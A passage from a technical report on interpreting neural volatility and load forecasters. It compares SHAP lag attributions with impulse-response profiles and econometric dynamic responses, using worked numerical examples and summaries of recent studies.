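SHAPformer's values also differ in meaning from marginal SHAP values. A network trained to minimise squared error from partial inputs learns roughly the expected outcome given the inputs it receives, so SHAPformer's values are closer to conditional SHAP. On the load data, Hertel and colleagues found that SHAPformer attributed most to past load, whereas permutation sampling on the ordinary transformer attributed more to the hour and the day of the week. They interpret this as a difference in what the two networks learned, which may be right, but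 the estimator and the treatment of missing inputs also differed. Running permutation sampling on SHAPformer as well would help to separate these causes.

### How the volatility study computed its profiles

Cortesi and colleagues used two estimators and several sample sizes in their volatility study. They computed profiles for the 13 repeated fits, as well as a profile for a representative network of each configuration to use in single-model charts.

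| Networks | Estimator | Background | Windows explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP and convolutional, repeated fits | DeepSHAP | 300 windows | 800 |
| MLP and convolutional, representative | DeepSHAP | 1,000 windows | 2,000 |
| LSTM, repeated fits | KernelSHAP | 25 centroids | 150 |
| LSTM, representative | KernelSHAP, 250 coalitions | 15 centroids | 100 |
| Transformer, all | KernelSHAP, 2,048 coalitions | 15 weighted centroids | 200 |

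A centroid is the average of a cluster of similar windows. Using centroids reduces the number of forecasts needed, but explaining 200 windows with 2,048 coalitions and 15 centroids still takes about 6 million forecasts per transformer. Averaging also smooths out day-to-day variation, which can change the credits of a non-linear network. A linear forecaster's credits stay the same because they depend only on the background mean, which weighted centroids preserve.

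Cortesi and colleagues first tried DeepSHAP on the transformer, but the software warned of an unsupported layer and the attributions did not add up to the predictions. They recomputed every transformer profile with KernelSHAP so as not to mix the two estimators within one comparison. They note that KernelSHAP partly forces the attributions to add up to the prediction, so passing that check was not enough to validate them.

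Instead, they tested whether the representative transformers' profiles were stable. They repeated the estimate with a new random sample of coalitions, then with 4,096 coalitions rather than 2,048. They measured the change as the sum of the absolute differences between two profiles and set a limit of 0.05.

| Transformer trained with | New sample of coalitions | 4,096 coalitions | Top ten lags shared |
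|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0132 | 0.0340 | 10 |
| Muon | 0.0086 | 0.0146 | 10 |
| SGD | 0.0026 | 0.0031 | 10 |

Adam, Muon and SGD are training algorithms, or optimizers. Even the largest difference, 0.034, means that only 1.7% of the total credit moved between lags. The transformer profiles therefore depend little on which coalitions the software draws.

In the table, doubling the budget changed all three profiles more than drawing a new sample of the original size did. If the errors were purely random, it should have changed them slightly less. A systematic error that shrinks as the budget grows, such as the inflation of small bars, would produce this pattern, but three networks are weak evidence for one.

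These checks don't test the use of 15 centroids or 200 explained windows. The study also reports no such checks for the LSTM, where the representative network's 100 credits are estimated from only 250 coalitions. Explaining fewer windows also adds noise. If a lag's credits are normally distributed and the windows are independent, its average absolute credit has a standard error of about 8% with 100 windows and 2% with 2,000.

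The protocol is reasonable for the study's main purpose, comparing optimizers within an architecture, because those comparisons use the same estimator, background data and explained windows. Comparing the convolutional network with the LSTM changes all three along with the architecture. If the LSTM's profile has a thicker tail, KernelSHAP's sampling errors may partly explain it.

In the journal version, Hertel and colleagues compared the estimated importance of each input with the values they got by applying SHAP to the rule that generated their artificial data. For the same transformer, the average error was 11.1 percentage points with KernelSHAP, 8.0 with permutation sampling and 5.4 with WindowSHAP, which also groups the inputs. The estimator also affected the measured spread between repeated fits. On the load data, the standard deviation of the importance values was 0.50 points with KernelSHAP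 and 0.75 with permutation sampling, so bands across random seeds are not directly comparable if the estimators differ.

The scale of the output can also change a profile. Suppose that on half the days only lag 1 differs from its baseline and raises the forecast of log variance by 1, while on the other half only lag 2 differs and lowers it by 1. The profile is then 0.5 for each lag. If we convert the forecasts to variance, with a baseline forecast of 1, the effects become +1.72 and −0.63, and the profile becomes 0.73 for lag 1 and 0.27 for lag 2. All networks in the volatility study predict standardised log variance, so this problem doesn't arise there.

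### What forecasting libraries do by default

Users of forecasting libraries can easily change the SHAP estimator without noticing. *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for the Python library Darts, applies the same commands to a linear regression and to DLinear, a PyTorch model. By default, Darts uses a formula for linear models on the regression and permutation sampling on DLinear. The tutorial attributes the difference between the two models' SHAP values to their architectures. But DLinear is also linear, and both estimators are exact for linear forecasters, so if the background data is the same, the difference must come from the fitted coefficients.

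The default background is the training data, but the software may use only part of it. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a new message that tells users when the library has sub-sampled the background. For gradient-boosted trees, an older Darts release uses TreeSHAP, an estimator designed for decision trees, and passes it the background only if the user selects a particular option. A comparison between boosted trees and a neural network could therefore treat missing inputs differently for each model, even if the analyst supplied the same background for both.

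Darts' *Shap Explainer for SKLearnModels* warns that the calculation assumes independent features, so it misses any influence one lag has on the target through another.

NeuralForecast, a library from Nixtla, offers KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, but its default is integrated gradients. This method averages each lag's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the lag's change from the baseline. In the one-unit example it gives 1.33 and 0.67, the same as DeepSHAP. The default baseline is all zeros, which represents an average window only if the data have a mean of zero. Integrated gradients also doesn't work for LSTMs in the library's recurrent mode, so an analyst who compares such an LSTM with an MLP has to override the default for at least the LSTM.

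Nixtla also warns that Shapley sampling can create unrealistic windows when inputs are correlated, and that one way of scaling the data stops the attributions from adding up to the forecast. It recommends scaling each window inside the model instead.

### A like-for-like comparison

An analyst who wants to compare architectures can remove most of these differences as follows:

1. Give every network the same lags and convert every forecast to the same units before computing SHAP. Treat any scaling of the inputs as part of the network.
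2. Use the same background windows for all networks, preferably real windows rather than centroids, and the same explained windows from the test period.
3. Use one estimator that needs only forecasts, such as permutation sampling, with the same budget and the same random orders for every network. If the estimator is KernelSHAP, turn off any feature selection, which sets small credits to zero.
4. Repeat the calculation with new random orders, a larger budget and a new background sample. Do this for every architecture, because some need larger budgets than others.
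5. Run DeepSHAP as well on the networks that support it. The gap between the two profiles of the same network shows how much difference the estimator can make.

Using the same estimator for every architecture need not take more computation. With 100 lags and 15 background windows, running through ten orderings of the lags, each forward and backward, requires about 30,000 forecasts per explanation. KernelSHAP with 2,048 coalitions and 15 centroids requires almost the same number. Adding background windows would increase the number of forecasts proportionally.

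The analyst can also use SHAPformer's grouping for an exact comparison without retraining. Ten blocks of lags have only 1,024 coalitions. With 100 background windows and 200 explained windows, evaluating all the coalitions takes about 20 million forecasts per network, roughly three times the computation for a transformer profile in the volatility study. The most recent lags can each have their own block, with wider blocks for older lags. If two architectures differ in their single-lag profiles but have nearly the same exact block profile, the analyst should suspect sampling error before concluding that one has a longer memory.

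## What does an impulse-response profile measure?

An impulse-response profile needs no coalitions and no background data. Cortesi and colleagues define it as

R(k, δ) = forecast when lag k is δ standard deviations above its mean and all other lags are at their means

The impulse-response profiles use 81 values of δ from −4 to 4 at each of 100 lags, which takes 8,100 forecasts. Each transformer's SHAP profile in the same study takes about 6 million.

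For a linear forecaster, the profile is a straight line:

R(k, δ) = R(k, 0) + bₖsₖδ

Here bₖ is the coefficient of lag k and sₖ is the lag's standard deviation. If the inputs are standardised, as in the volatility study, the slope equals the coefficient.

### How to read the curve

Networks can produce profiles with many other shapes. The table shows the profile of lag 1 for some simple forecasters, where lag 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tanh function is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1.

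| Forecast | δ = −2 | δ = −1 | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × lag 1 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| tanh(lag 1) | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| max(0, lag 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 × (lag 1)² | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The slope at δ = 0 measures how strongly the forecast reacts to small changes around the average window. A lag can still affect the forecast when this slope is zero, as the squared forecaster shows.

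The tanh forecaster saturates. The first standard deviation of a shock adds 0.76 to the forecast, and the second adds only 0.20. A volatility network with this profile responds to an extreme day much as it does to a turbulent one.

To check for asymmetry, the analyst can compute R(k, δ) + R(k, −δ) − 2R(k, 0). This is zero whenever a rise and a fall of the same size have equal and opposite effects, even if the response is nonlinear in δ. At δ = 2, it is 0 for the first two forecasters and 2 for the others.

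As with SHAP, the units of the output matter: a rising profile that is straight in log variance curves upwards in variance.

A single importance number can't distinguish these shapes. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series*, simulated systems in which one series X has a linear, saturating, sign-changing or threshold effect on the next value of another series Y. They trained networks on each system and scored the influence of X by the standard deviation of its contributions to the forecasts. The average scores all lay between 0.63 and 0.65. The linear and saturating systems would be expected to score similarly, because both effects were straight lines cut off at nearly the same height (1.2 and 1.0). The threshold system is better evidence, because X had no effect when its size was below 0.6 and an effect of 1.6 in either direction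 beyond that, yet its score was almost the same as the linear system's. The bars of a SHAP lag profile have the same limitation.

### Response surfaces and difference surfaces

Plotting R against both the lag k and the size δ of the change gives a response surface. The slice of this surface at a single lag is that lag's profile, and a slice at a single δ shows how the response varies across lags.

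Cortesi and colleagues compute a difference surface by subtracting the surface of a network trained with Adam from that of one trained with Muon. A height of 0.2 at lag 5 and δ = 3 means that the Muon network's forecast is 0.2 higher than the Adam network's when lag 5 is three standard deviations above its mean. At δ = 0 the height is the same for every lag, because the input is always the average window. Subtracting this constant leaves only the difference in how the networks respond.

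Cortesi and colleagues correctly interpret a difference surface that is not a plane as a sign that the disagreement depends on the input. Two linear forecasters can also produce such a surface, so it is little evidence of non-linearity. For example, the difference between 0.5 × lag 1 + 0.3 × lag 2 and 0.4 × lag 1 + 0.4 × lag 2 is 0.1δ at lag 1 and −0.1δ at lag 2, so the surface twists between the lags and no plane fits it. An analyst can test whether two networks differ in their non-linearity by checking whether the difference bends as δ changes at a single lag.

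These surfaces cover only windows in which at most one lag is away from its mean. If two forecasters differ only by a lag 1 × lag 2 term, their difference surface is zero everywhere, although their forecasts differ on most real days. The surfaces in the volatility study also come from one representative network per configuration, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

### The econometric impulse response

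Economists already used the term "impulse response" for the difference between two future paths of a series, one with an extra shock today and one without it. Gouriéroux and Lee (2023), in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions and Local Projections*, trace the idea to Ragnar Frisch in 1933. Ballarin (2025), in *Impulse Response Analysis of Structural Nonlinear Time Series Models*, credits Christopher Sims's 1980 work on vector autoregressions with drawing attention to the study of such dynamics. This report calls the economists' version a "dynamic impulse response" to distinguish it from the profile R(k, δ).

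Suppose a series follows the rule

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.3 x(t−1) + noise

and a forecaster has learned it exactly. The profile of lag 1 has a slope of 0.5 and that of lag 2 a slope of 0.3. Now add a shock of 1 to today's value and follow the series forward:

- After one step, the series is higher by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- After two steps, it is higher by 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55.
- After three steps, it is higher by 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.425.

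The profile and the dynamic response agree at the first step and then differ. At the second step, both include the shock's direct effect of 0.3, which is the slope of lag 2. The dynamic response also includes 0.25 that comes through the value in between, which the shock also raised. The profile excludes this indirect effect because it holds that value fixed. The distinction resembles the one between partial autocorrelation and autocorrelation.

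An analyst who confuses how long a shock lasts with which lags a forecaster uses can badly misjudge the forecaster's memory. If x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise, the best forecaster uses only lag 1, and the profiles for all other lags are flat, but 12% of a shock remains after 20 steps. In the moving-average series from the section on the Shapley formula, each value is a new shock plus 0.5 times the previous shock. A shock to that series has no effect after one step, yet the best forecaster uses many lags.

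In the volatility study, Cortesi and colleagues call R(k, δ) an impulse response and describe an LSTM's surface as showing sensitivity to "volatility shocks at specific lags". From this wording, an econometrician could easily mistake the lag axis for the time since a shock and mistakenly read the surface as a measure of how long volatility shocks last.

Econometricians also plot cumulated responses, which add up the effects to date. In the example above, these are 1, 1.5, 2.05 and 2.475, including the shock itself. Cumulated and single-date responses are easy to confuse, even within econometrics. Gouriéroux and Lee (2025), in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, define the response as the difference between the two paths at a single date, but their formula for the linear case gives the cumulated sum.

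### What non-linearity adds

In a linear model, the dynamic response is the same whatever the history of the series, and doubling the shock doubles it. It also doesn't depend on later shocks, because these move the shocked and unshocked paths equally. Gouriéroux and Lee point out that non-linear models generally have none of these properties. One of their examples is a series whose next value is 1 plus noise if today's value is above 0, and noise alone otherwise.

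Suppose today's value would have been −0.5 without a shock. A shock of 0.3 leaves it below 0 and has no effect on tomorrow's value. A shock of 0.8 lifts it above 0 and raises tomorrow's value by 1. If today's value would have been 0.2 instead, the shock of 0.8 has no effect on tomorrow's value. A shock of −0.8 lowers tomorrow's value by 1. The response therefore depends on the history and on the size and sign of the shock.

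The response also depends on later noise. When the shock raises tomorrow's value by 1, the two paths still differ on the following day only if tomorrow's noise is between −1 and 0. If the noise has a standard normal distribution, this happens 34% of the time. The average response is then 1 after one step, 0.34 after two and 0.12 after three, but for any particular pair of paths the difference at each step is either 1 or 0.

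Generalised impulse responses handle this randomness by averaging. Potter (1999), in *Nonlinear impulse response functions*, develops them for non-linear time series, and Koop, Pesaran and Potter (1996), in *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models*, for several series at once. For a given history, the response after h steps is

average value after h steps, given the history and a shock of δ today − average value after h steps, given the history alone

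The averages cover all shocks that the condition doesn't fix. The analyst can then average the results over many histories. Gouriéroux and Lee object to definitions that don't condition on the history, because a shock can have very different effects near a tipping point than far from one, but Ballarin uses such a definition.

The response also depends on how the shock is applied. Gouriéroux and Lee add δ to whatever shock occurs today, while the generalised response fixes today's shock at δ. In the threshold example, suppose yesterday's value was below 0, so today's value is pure noise. Fixing the shock at 0.8 raises tomorrow's average value from 0.5 to 1, a response of 0.5. Adding 0.8 to a random shock raises the chance that today's value is above 0 from 50% to 79%, so the response is only 0.29.

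### Which shock?

To estimate a dynamic response, an analyst has to identify the shocks. With a single series, this is possible in principle. Past values imply a distribution for today's value, and the shock measures where in that distribution the value fell. For example, a value at the 84th percentile corresponds to a standard normal shock of about +1. Gouriéroux and Lee show that, apart from irregular cases and the choice of sign, the data determine this shock uniquely. But a network trained to minimise squared error predicts only the mean of the distribution, so the analyst also needs a model of the noise.

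With several series, the shocks are no longer unique. Two independent standard normal shocks form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are therefore another pair of independent standard normal shocks, and a model based on them can fit the data equally well. Linear models also have this problem, but Gouriéroux and Lee show that it is worse in non-linear ones, because each ring of points around the cloud's centre can rotate by a different angle. The competing models make the same forecasts but can have different impulse responses. Ballarin notes that generalised impulse responses don't solve this problem by themselves.

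One way around this problem is to change the observed value instead of the shock. Gallant, Rossi and Tauchen (1993), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Structures*, compare forecasts from a changed starting point with forecasts from a baseline. Gouriéroux and Lee (2023) dismissed this definition as "no longer used", because a shock has to be independent of the past. In 2025 they reintroduced it as the "pseudo" impulse response, because the data determine it even when the shocks are ambiguous.

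The pseudo response links the two meanings of "impulse response". If a network predicts the mean correctly, R(1, δ) − R(1, 0) is the average one-step pseudo response to a change in the latest value when the rest of the window is at its mean. The profiles of older lags have no such counterpart, because they hold more recent values fixed. The profile of lag 2, for example, keeps today's value at its mean, even though a different value yesterday would usually have led to a different value today.

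### Computing dynamic responses from a network

A network that predicts one step ahead can also produce dynamic responses if the analyst runs it forward:

1. Take a real window and draw a random sequence of future shocks, for example from the network's past errors.
2. Add the extra shock δ to the first value of one path and leave the other path unchanged.
3. On each path, forecast the next value, add the next random shock, put the result into the window as the new lag 1 and drop the oldest lag. Use the same random shocks on both paths.
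4. Subtract the unshocked path from the shocked one at every step, and average over many sequences of shocks.

This version assumes that shocks are added to the forecast. *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (Virolainen, 2026) drops that assumption and feeds the shocks into the network together with the past values. To recover the shocks, Virolainen uses an outside variable that changes their distribution, here an index of economic uncertainty, and trains a classifier to tell the real data from data with the index values shuffled. Under the paper's assumptions, the classifier can perform as well as possible only by reconstructing the shocks, leaving just their order and sign undetermined.

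Virolainen applied the method to monthly data on US industrial production and oil prices from 1974 to January 2026. Industrial production reacted somewhat more strongly to negative oil price shocks than to positive ones, and more strongly when its recent growth was low. These differences should be interpreted cautiously because the method recovers shocks imperfectly. In simulations with 500 observations, slightly fewer than in the real data, the recovered shocks had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones. With 2,000 observations, the average was still only about 0.90. Virolainen also found that training runs with similar losses could recover materially different shocks.

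*From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series*, a 2026 paper on neural autoregressions, instead uses a network whose coefficients change over time and allows only the links in a learned causal graph. It computes the response at a given date recursively from these coefficients, much as in the two-lag example above. The response can therefore differ between dates, but doubling the shock still doubles the response if the shock doesn't alter the coefficients.

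An error band for a dynamic response has to reflect uncertainty about both the fitted model and the distribution of the shocks. *Bandwidth-Free Inference for Recursive Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions* (Vianna, 2026) proves that a full bootstrap can do this. Each repetition simulates a new series, refits the model, recalculates its errors and computes the response again. Drawing new future shocks without refitting measures only the simulation error, so the band would shrink towards zero width as the number of simulated paths grew, even if the model were badly estimated. The proof covers models with a fixed number of parameters and well-behaved estimates. It doesn't obviously extend to large networks, where different random seeds can lead to different solutions.

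Local projections regress the value h steps ahead on today's shock, with a separate regression for each horizon, which avoids running a model forward. Zhiheng You (2026), in *How Well Are State-Dependent Local Projections Capturing Nonlinearities?*, shows that the linear version misses non-linear effects if the shocks are symmetrically distributed. For example, if tomorrow's value is the square of today's shock, positive and negative shocks cancel out and the estimated slope is zero. Adding the squared shock and letting the shock's effect vary with the state of the economy gave the best approximation in You's comparison.

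*Causal State-Dependent Local Projections* (2026) points out that even if a shock is unpredictable, its positive part may be predictable, so regressions with non-linear shock terms need stronger assumptions. According to *Semiparametric Local Projections* (2026), regressions with state-dependent effects fail to recover the true response when the shock is large and the state is endogenous.

### Changing one lag in real windows

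The profile R(k, δ) describes the network's behaviour around a single artificial window. Kuskova and colleagues use individual conditional expectation (ICE), a method from 2015, to make the same kind of change in real windows. For each window, they set one lag to a value x, leave everything else as it was, and subtract the original forecast from the new one. The lag-specific curve is the average over all windows:

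gₖ(x) = average of [forecast with lag k set to x − original forecast]

If a forecast is a sum of separate functions of each lag, the averaged curve is the profile shifted up or down by a constant. When lags interact, the two can differ in shape. Suppose the lags in the previous section's one-unit network, max(0, lag 1 + lag 2 − 1), are independent and standard normal. With lag 2 at its mean of 0, raising lag 1 from 0 to 1 leaves the forecast at 0, so the profile shows no effect. The averaged curve rises by 0.32 over the same range, because lag 2 is often high enough for lag 1 to matter.

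It needs more computation. With 200 windows, the 8,100 forecasts at the start of this section become about 1.6 million. Like the profile, it can also produce implausible windows, because it sets a lag to an arbitrary value.

Averaging can also hide interactions. If a forecaster predicts lag 1 × lag 2, the effect of lag 1 is positive when lag 2 is positive and negative when lag 2 is negative. The average curve is flat if lag 2 is symmetric around zero and independent of lag 1. Plotting the curves of individual windows reveals the effect, as does averaging separately over windows with high and low values of lag 2. Kuskova and colleagues similarly split annual data on democracy in 139 countries by previous election quality. Their network's prediction of election quality hardly responded to judicial constraints on the government where previous election quality had been low, but responded strongly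 where it had been higher.

Those curves come from setting all lags of a variable to the same value at once, so they show the effect of a sustained change, which is a different quantity. In the series with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, the combined curve has a slope of 0.8.

Kuskova and colleagues also computed lag-specific curves for a network with four lags, trained on the threshold system. Lag 1 of X had by far the strongest effect, lags 2 and 3 had weaker ones, and the curve for lag 4 was nearly flat. In the simulated system, the next value of Y depends only on the latest values of X and Y, so the correct curves for lags 2 to 4 are completely flat. The network probably assigned part of lag 1's effect to older values of X, which are correlated with the latest one. Kuskova and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way effects fade over time in the simulated system. That would explain a dynamic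 response, in which a change in X carries over into later values of X and Y, but lag-specific curves hold those later values fixed.

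## When do SHAP and impulse responses disagree about the same model?

An impulse response changes one lag in an otherwise average window. SHAP can include the same change, but it averages the effect with those from many windows in which some of the other lags have already changed. How much the two methods disagree depends on whether the other lags alter that lag's effect.

### The impulse response inside the Shapley formula

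Take SHAP with each lag's mean as the baseline. The payoff v(S) is then the forecast with today's values for the lags in S and means for all the others. When lag k joins the empty coalition, the average window becomes a window in which only lag k differs from its mean. If today's value of lag k is δ standard deviations above the mean, this step changes the forecast by

v({k}) − v(∅) = R(k, δ) − R(k, 0)

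The right-hand side is the impulse response of lag k minus the forecast at the mean window. In the Shapley formula for p lags, the empty coalition has a weight of 0!(p − 1)!/p! = 1/p, so this term's weight is 1% with 100 lags.

The remaining weight belongs to larger coalitions. Let Aₛ be the average change in the forecast when lag k joins s other lags. Each coalition size has the same total weight, so

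φₖ = (A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₚ₋₁) ÷ p

A₀ is the impulse response. The last term, Aₚ₋₁, is the effect of deleting lag k, which is the forecast for the actual window minus the forecast with only lag k reset to its mean. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies attribution methods by how they remove inputs and summarise the results. It describes the effect of including one input, the effect of removing one input and the Shapley value as three summaries of the same payoffs.

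The two methods agree exactly if the forecaster is additive, meaning that

forecast = a + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ)

If the forecast is a sum of functions gₖ, one for each lag, switching lag k from its mean mₖ to xₖ changes the forecast by gₖ(xₖ) − gₖ(mₖ), regardless of which other lags have already switched. All the Aₛ are therefore equal, even if the gₖ curve or saturate.

The converse also holds. SHAP values add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast, so if every SHAP value equals its lag's impulse response in every window, the forecast must be a constant plus a sum of single-lag functions. So with this baseline, any disagreement comes from interactions between lags.

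An analyst can therefore check for interactions without computing SHAP, by adding the impulse responses for today's values to the forecast at the mean window and comparing the total with the actual forecast. The gap is the net joint effect of the lags in that window. For 100 lags, this takes 102 forecasts. Joint effects can cancel out in a single window, so it is worth checking many.

If the background is a sample of windows instead of the mean, an additive forecaster's SHAP value becomes gₖ(xₖ) minus the average of gₖ over the sample. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) restate this known result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The SHAP curve keeps its shape but shifts up or down. For the forecaster 0.25 × (lag 1)², where lag 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, the impulse response is 0 and the SHAP value is −0.25 when lag 1 is 0. In the volatility study,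 Cortesi and colleagues use several background windows or centroids for SHAP but the mean window for impulse responses, so the two sets of results could differ slightly even for an additive network.

### When one lag changes the effect of another

Consider a forecaster with an interaction:

forecast = 0.5 × lag 1 + lag 1 × lag 2

Both lags have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Today lag 1 is 2 and lag 2 is 1, so the forecast is 3. The forecast would be 1 if only lag 1 had today's value, and 0 if only lag 2 did or if neither did.

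| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse response | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Effect of deletion | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If the lags are independent and normally distributed, lag 2 accounts for 41% of the SHAP lag profile. But its impulse response is zero for every δ, because the forecaster multiplies lag 2 by lag 1, which stays at zero. An analyst who saw only the impulse response would wrongly conclude that the forecaster ignores lag 2.

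The impulse responses leave out the joint effect of 2, and the deletion effects count it twice. SHAP splits it equally between the lags, so each lag's SHAP value is halfway between its impulse response and its deletion effect. This holds for any number of lags, provided they interact only in pairs.

LSTMs have this kind of multiplication built in. The network reads lag 1 last, and lag 1 helps to set the forget gate that scales what remains of lag 2. A simplified version is

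forecast = gate × lag 2, where gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × lag 1))

The gate is 0.5 when lag 1 is at its mean of 0, 0.88 when lag 1 is 1, and 0.12 when lag 1 is −1. The impulse response of lag 2 is a straight line with slope 0.5, which is correct only on days when lag 1 is average. The impulse response of lag 1 is flat because lag 2 is held at zero, so the gate multiplies zero. If lag 1 is 1 and lag 2 is 2, SHAP attributes 0.38 to lag 1 and 1.38 to lag 2. A real LSTM has other routes from lag 1 to the output, so the impulse response of lag 1 would rarely be completely flat. It can still badly understate the importance of a lag that affects the output mainly through the gates.

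In a transformer, the interaction comes from attention. Leemann and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer cannot represent an additive model of text, apart from trivial cases. Attention weights sum to one, so if a text consists of one repeated word, the network averages identical vectors and its output doesn't depend on the number of repetitions. An additive model would add the word's score for each repetition.

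This proof doesn't carry over directly to forecasting because it relies on texts of different lengths and leaves out positional embeddings, whereas a forecaster's window has a fixed length. Attention computes an ordinary weighted sum of the lags if its weights depend only on position, and the lags interact once the weights also depend on their values.

Suppose a network weights each of 100 lags in proportion to e^(value) and outputs the weighted average. In the average window, where every lag is 0, raising one lag to 2 raises the forecast by 0.14. If ten other lags are already at 2, the same change adds only 0.05, because that lag shares the attention with the other ten. Volatile days tend to cluster, so in a volatility forecaster of this kind, an impulse response measured from the average window would overstate the effect of a typical volatile day.

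### Equal profiles, different responses

Disagreement can also run the other way, with identical SHAP profiles and different impulse responses. Take three forecasters, again with lags that have mean 0 and the same variance:

- Forecaster A: lag 1 + 0.5 × lag 2
- Forecaster B: −lag 1 − 0.5 × lag 2
- Forecaster C: |lag 1| + 0.5 × |lag 2|

With a baseline of zero, the SHAP values of A, B and C have the same absolute size in every window. Their profiles are therefore identical, at 0.67 for lag 1 and 0.33 for lag 2, and so are their unscaled averages. But the impulse response of lag 1 is a rising line for A, a falling line for B and a V for C. If the models were volatility forecasters, A would predict calm after an unusually calm day, while B and C would predict turbulence.

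All three are additive, so the underlying SHAP values match the impulse responses exactly. The difference disappears only when the analyst averages the absolute SHAP values.

In the volatility study, recent lags also dominated the convolutional networks' SHAP profiles whichever optimizer Cortesi and colleagues used. But the networks' response to the latest value differed between optimizers, both in its curvature and in how much it dampened large shocks.

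### Can a SHAP value predict the effect of a change?

A lag with a high value can have a positive SHAP value even when raising the lag further would lower the forecast. This happens even in the simple interaction above. If lag 1 is 2 and lag 2 is −0.75, lag 1 has a SHAP value of 0.25 and an impulse response of 1, but raising lag 1 to 2.1 lowers the forecast from −0.5 to −0.525.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem affects every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property, here with the average forecast over the background data as the baseline. Linearity corresponds to the additivity property, so in a sum of single-lag functions, each lag receives the credit for its own function.

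The theorems assume that the class of possible models includes functions that bend sharply, a condition that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* says neural networks easily satisfy. They also assume that the background data extends beyond the small range of inputs where the analyst wants to know the model's behaviour.

Suppose an analyst sees only the attributions for today's window and has to decide whether a small increase in lag 1 would raise or lower the forecast. A decision rule's score is its probability of being correct when the forecast would rise plus its probability of being correct when the forecast would fall, each calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rise" scores 1 + 0 = 1. The theorems show that no rule based on the attributions can score above 1.

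Two forecasters show why. Let lag 1 have mean 0 and variance 1 in the background data:

- Forecaster D: lag 1
- Forecaster E: 1 + lag 1 − (lag 1)²

When lag 1 is 1, both forecasts are 1, and both average 0 over the background. Completeness therefore requires SHAP to give lag 1 a credit of 1 in both forecasters. But raising lag 1 to 1.1 raises the first forecast to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.89. A rule that predicts the change from the credit alone would predict the same change for both forecasters, so it cannot be right about both.

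The SHAP credit determines how far the curve at today's value is above or below its average, but not the slope there. In a rich class of models, one can bend the curve near today's value in either direction and adjust it elsewhere to keep the average unchanged. This is why the background has to extend beyond the range in question. Even a simple function can have a credit and a slope with opposite signs. Forecaster E is a quadratic, and when lag 1 is 1, its credit is positive and its slope is negative.

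They recommend instead defining the question concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly at the relevant inputs. To find out whether raising lag 1 by up to 0.5 would raise today's forecast, an analyst can start from today's window and try many random increases within that range. If the forecast falls for 5% of the possible increases, there is a 0.6% chance that 100 random trials would include none of them.

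An impulse-response profile also evaluates the model directly, but around the average window. In the interaction example with lag 1 at 2 and lag 2 at 1, raising lag 2 by a small amount raises the forecast by twice that amount. The impulse response of lag 2 shows no effect, and dividing lag 2's SHAP value by its distance from the mean gives half the true effect. The ICE curves from the previous section give the right answer because they start from real windows.

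The theorems don't cover the ordinary gradient because it isn't complete. A non-zero gradient gives the correct direction for a small enough change, but it can give the wrong direction for a larger one. When lag 1 is 0.45, Forecaster E has a positive gradient, but raising lag 1 to 1 lowers the forecast from about 1.25 to 1.

### How much do the theorems rule out?

These are worst-case results, and they don't apply if the analyst already knows that the model is simple. For a linear forecaster, the analyst can recover the coefficient bₖ from the credit bₖ(xₖ − mₖ) whenever the lag differs from its mean. Knowing only that the forecast never falls as lag 1 rises would rule out Forecaster E. A trained network may well respond this smoothly, but the SHAP value is not evidence that it does.

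The theorems also concern attributions for a single window, and SHAP values from many windows contain much more information. For an additive forecaster, plotting the SHAP values for lag k against the lag's values traces the whole curve gₖ, apart from a vertical shift, and would distinguish D from E.

Günther and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a different method. They consider all the models that would give the same prediction for one input, and ask whether keeping only those that also match the explanation makes this set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points, but uninformative about trees of unlimited depth.

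SHAP is uninformative even about sums of single-input trees of unlimited depth. It recovers each tree's contribution exactly, but that contribution gives almost no information about the tree's output at other values of its input. The proofs use trees with arbitrarily small leaves, which are probably far more irregular than a trained forecaster, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks than its general form suggests. Günther and colleagues propose making explanations informative by either disclosing that the model is simple or robust, or explaining a whole region instead of one point.

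*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one group of correlated features is enough to make standard attributions fail, even for extremely simple functions. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. In the interaction example, giving the two lags a joint credit of 3 would be accurate, but it would not show how they combine.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both point reliably to a helpful change in the input and vary continuously with the input. A method can do both under restrictive conditions, such as when the model is linear.

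*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) instead changes the background data to inputs that resemble the one being explained but have a different outcome. With 100 nearest neighbours as the background, the method guided changes to inputs better than the standard attribution methods on three datasets. A forecasting analyst could likewise compare a turbulent window with similar windows whose forecast volatility is low. The attributions would explain the difference between those forecasts, but they wouldn't show the forecast at every value in between.

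### SHAP for the lags, response surfaces for the shape

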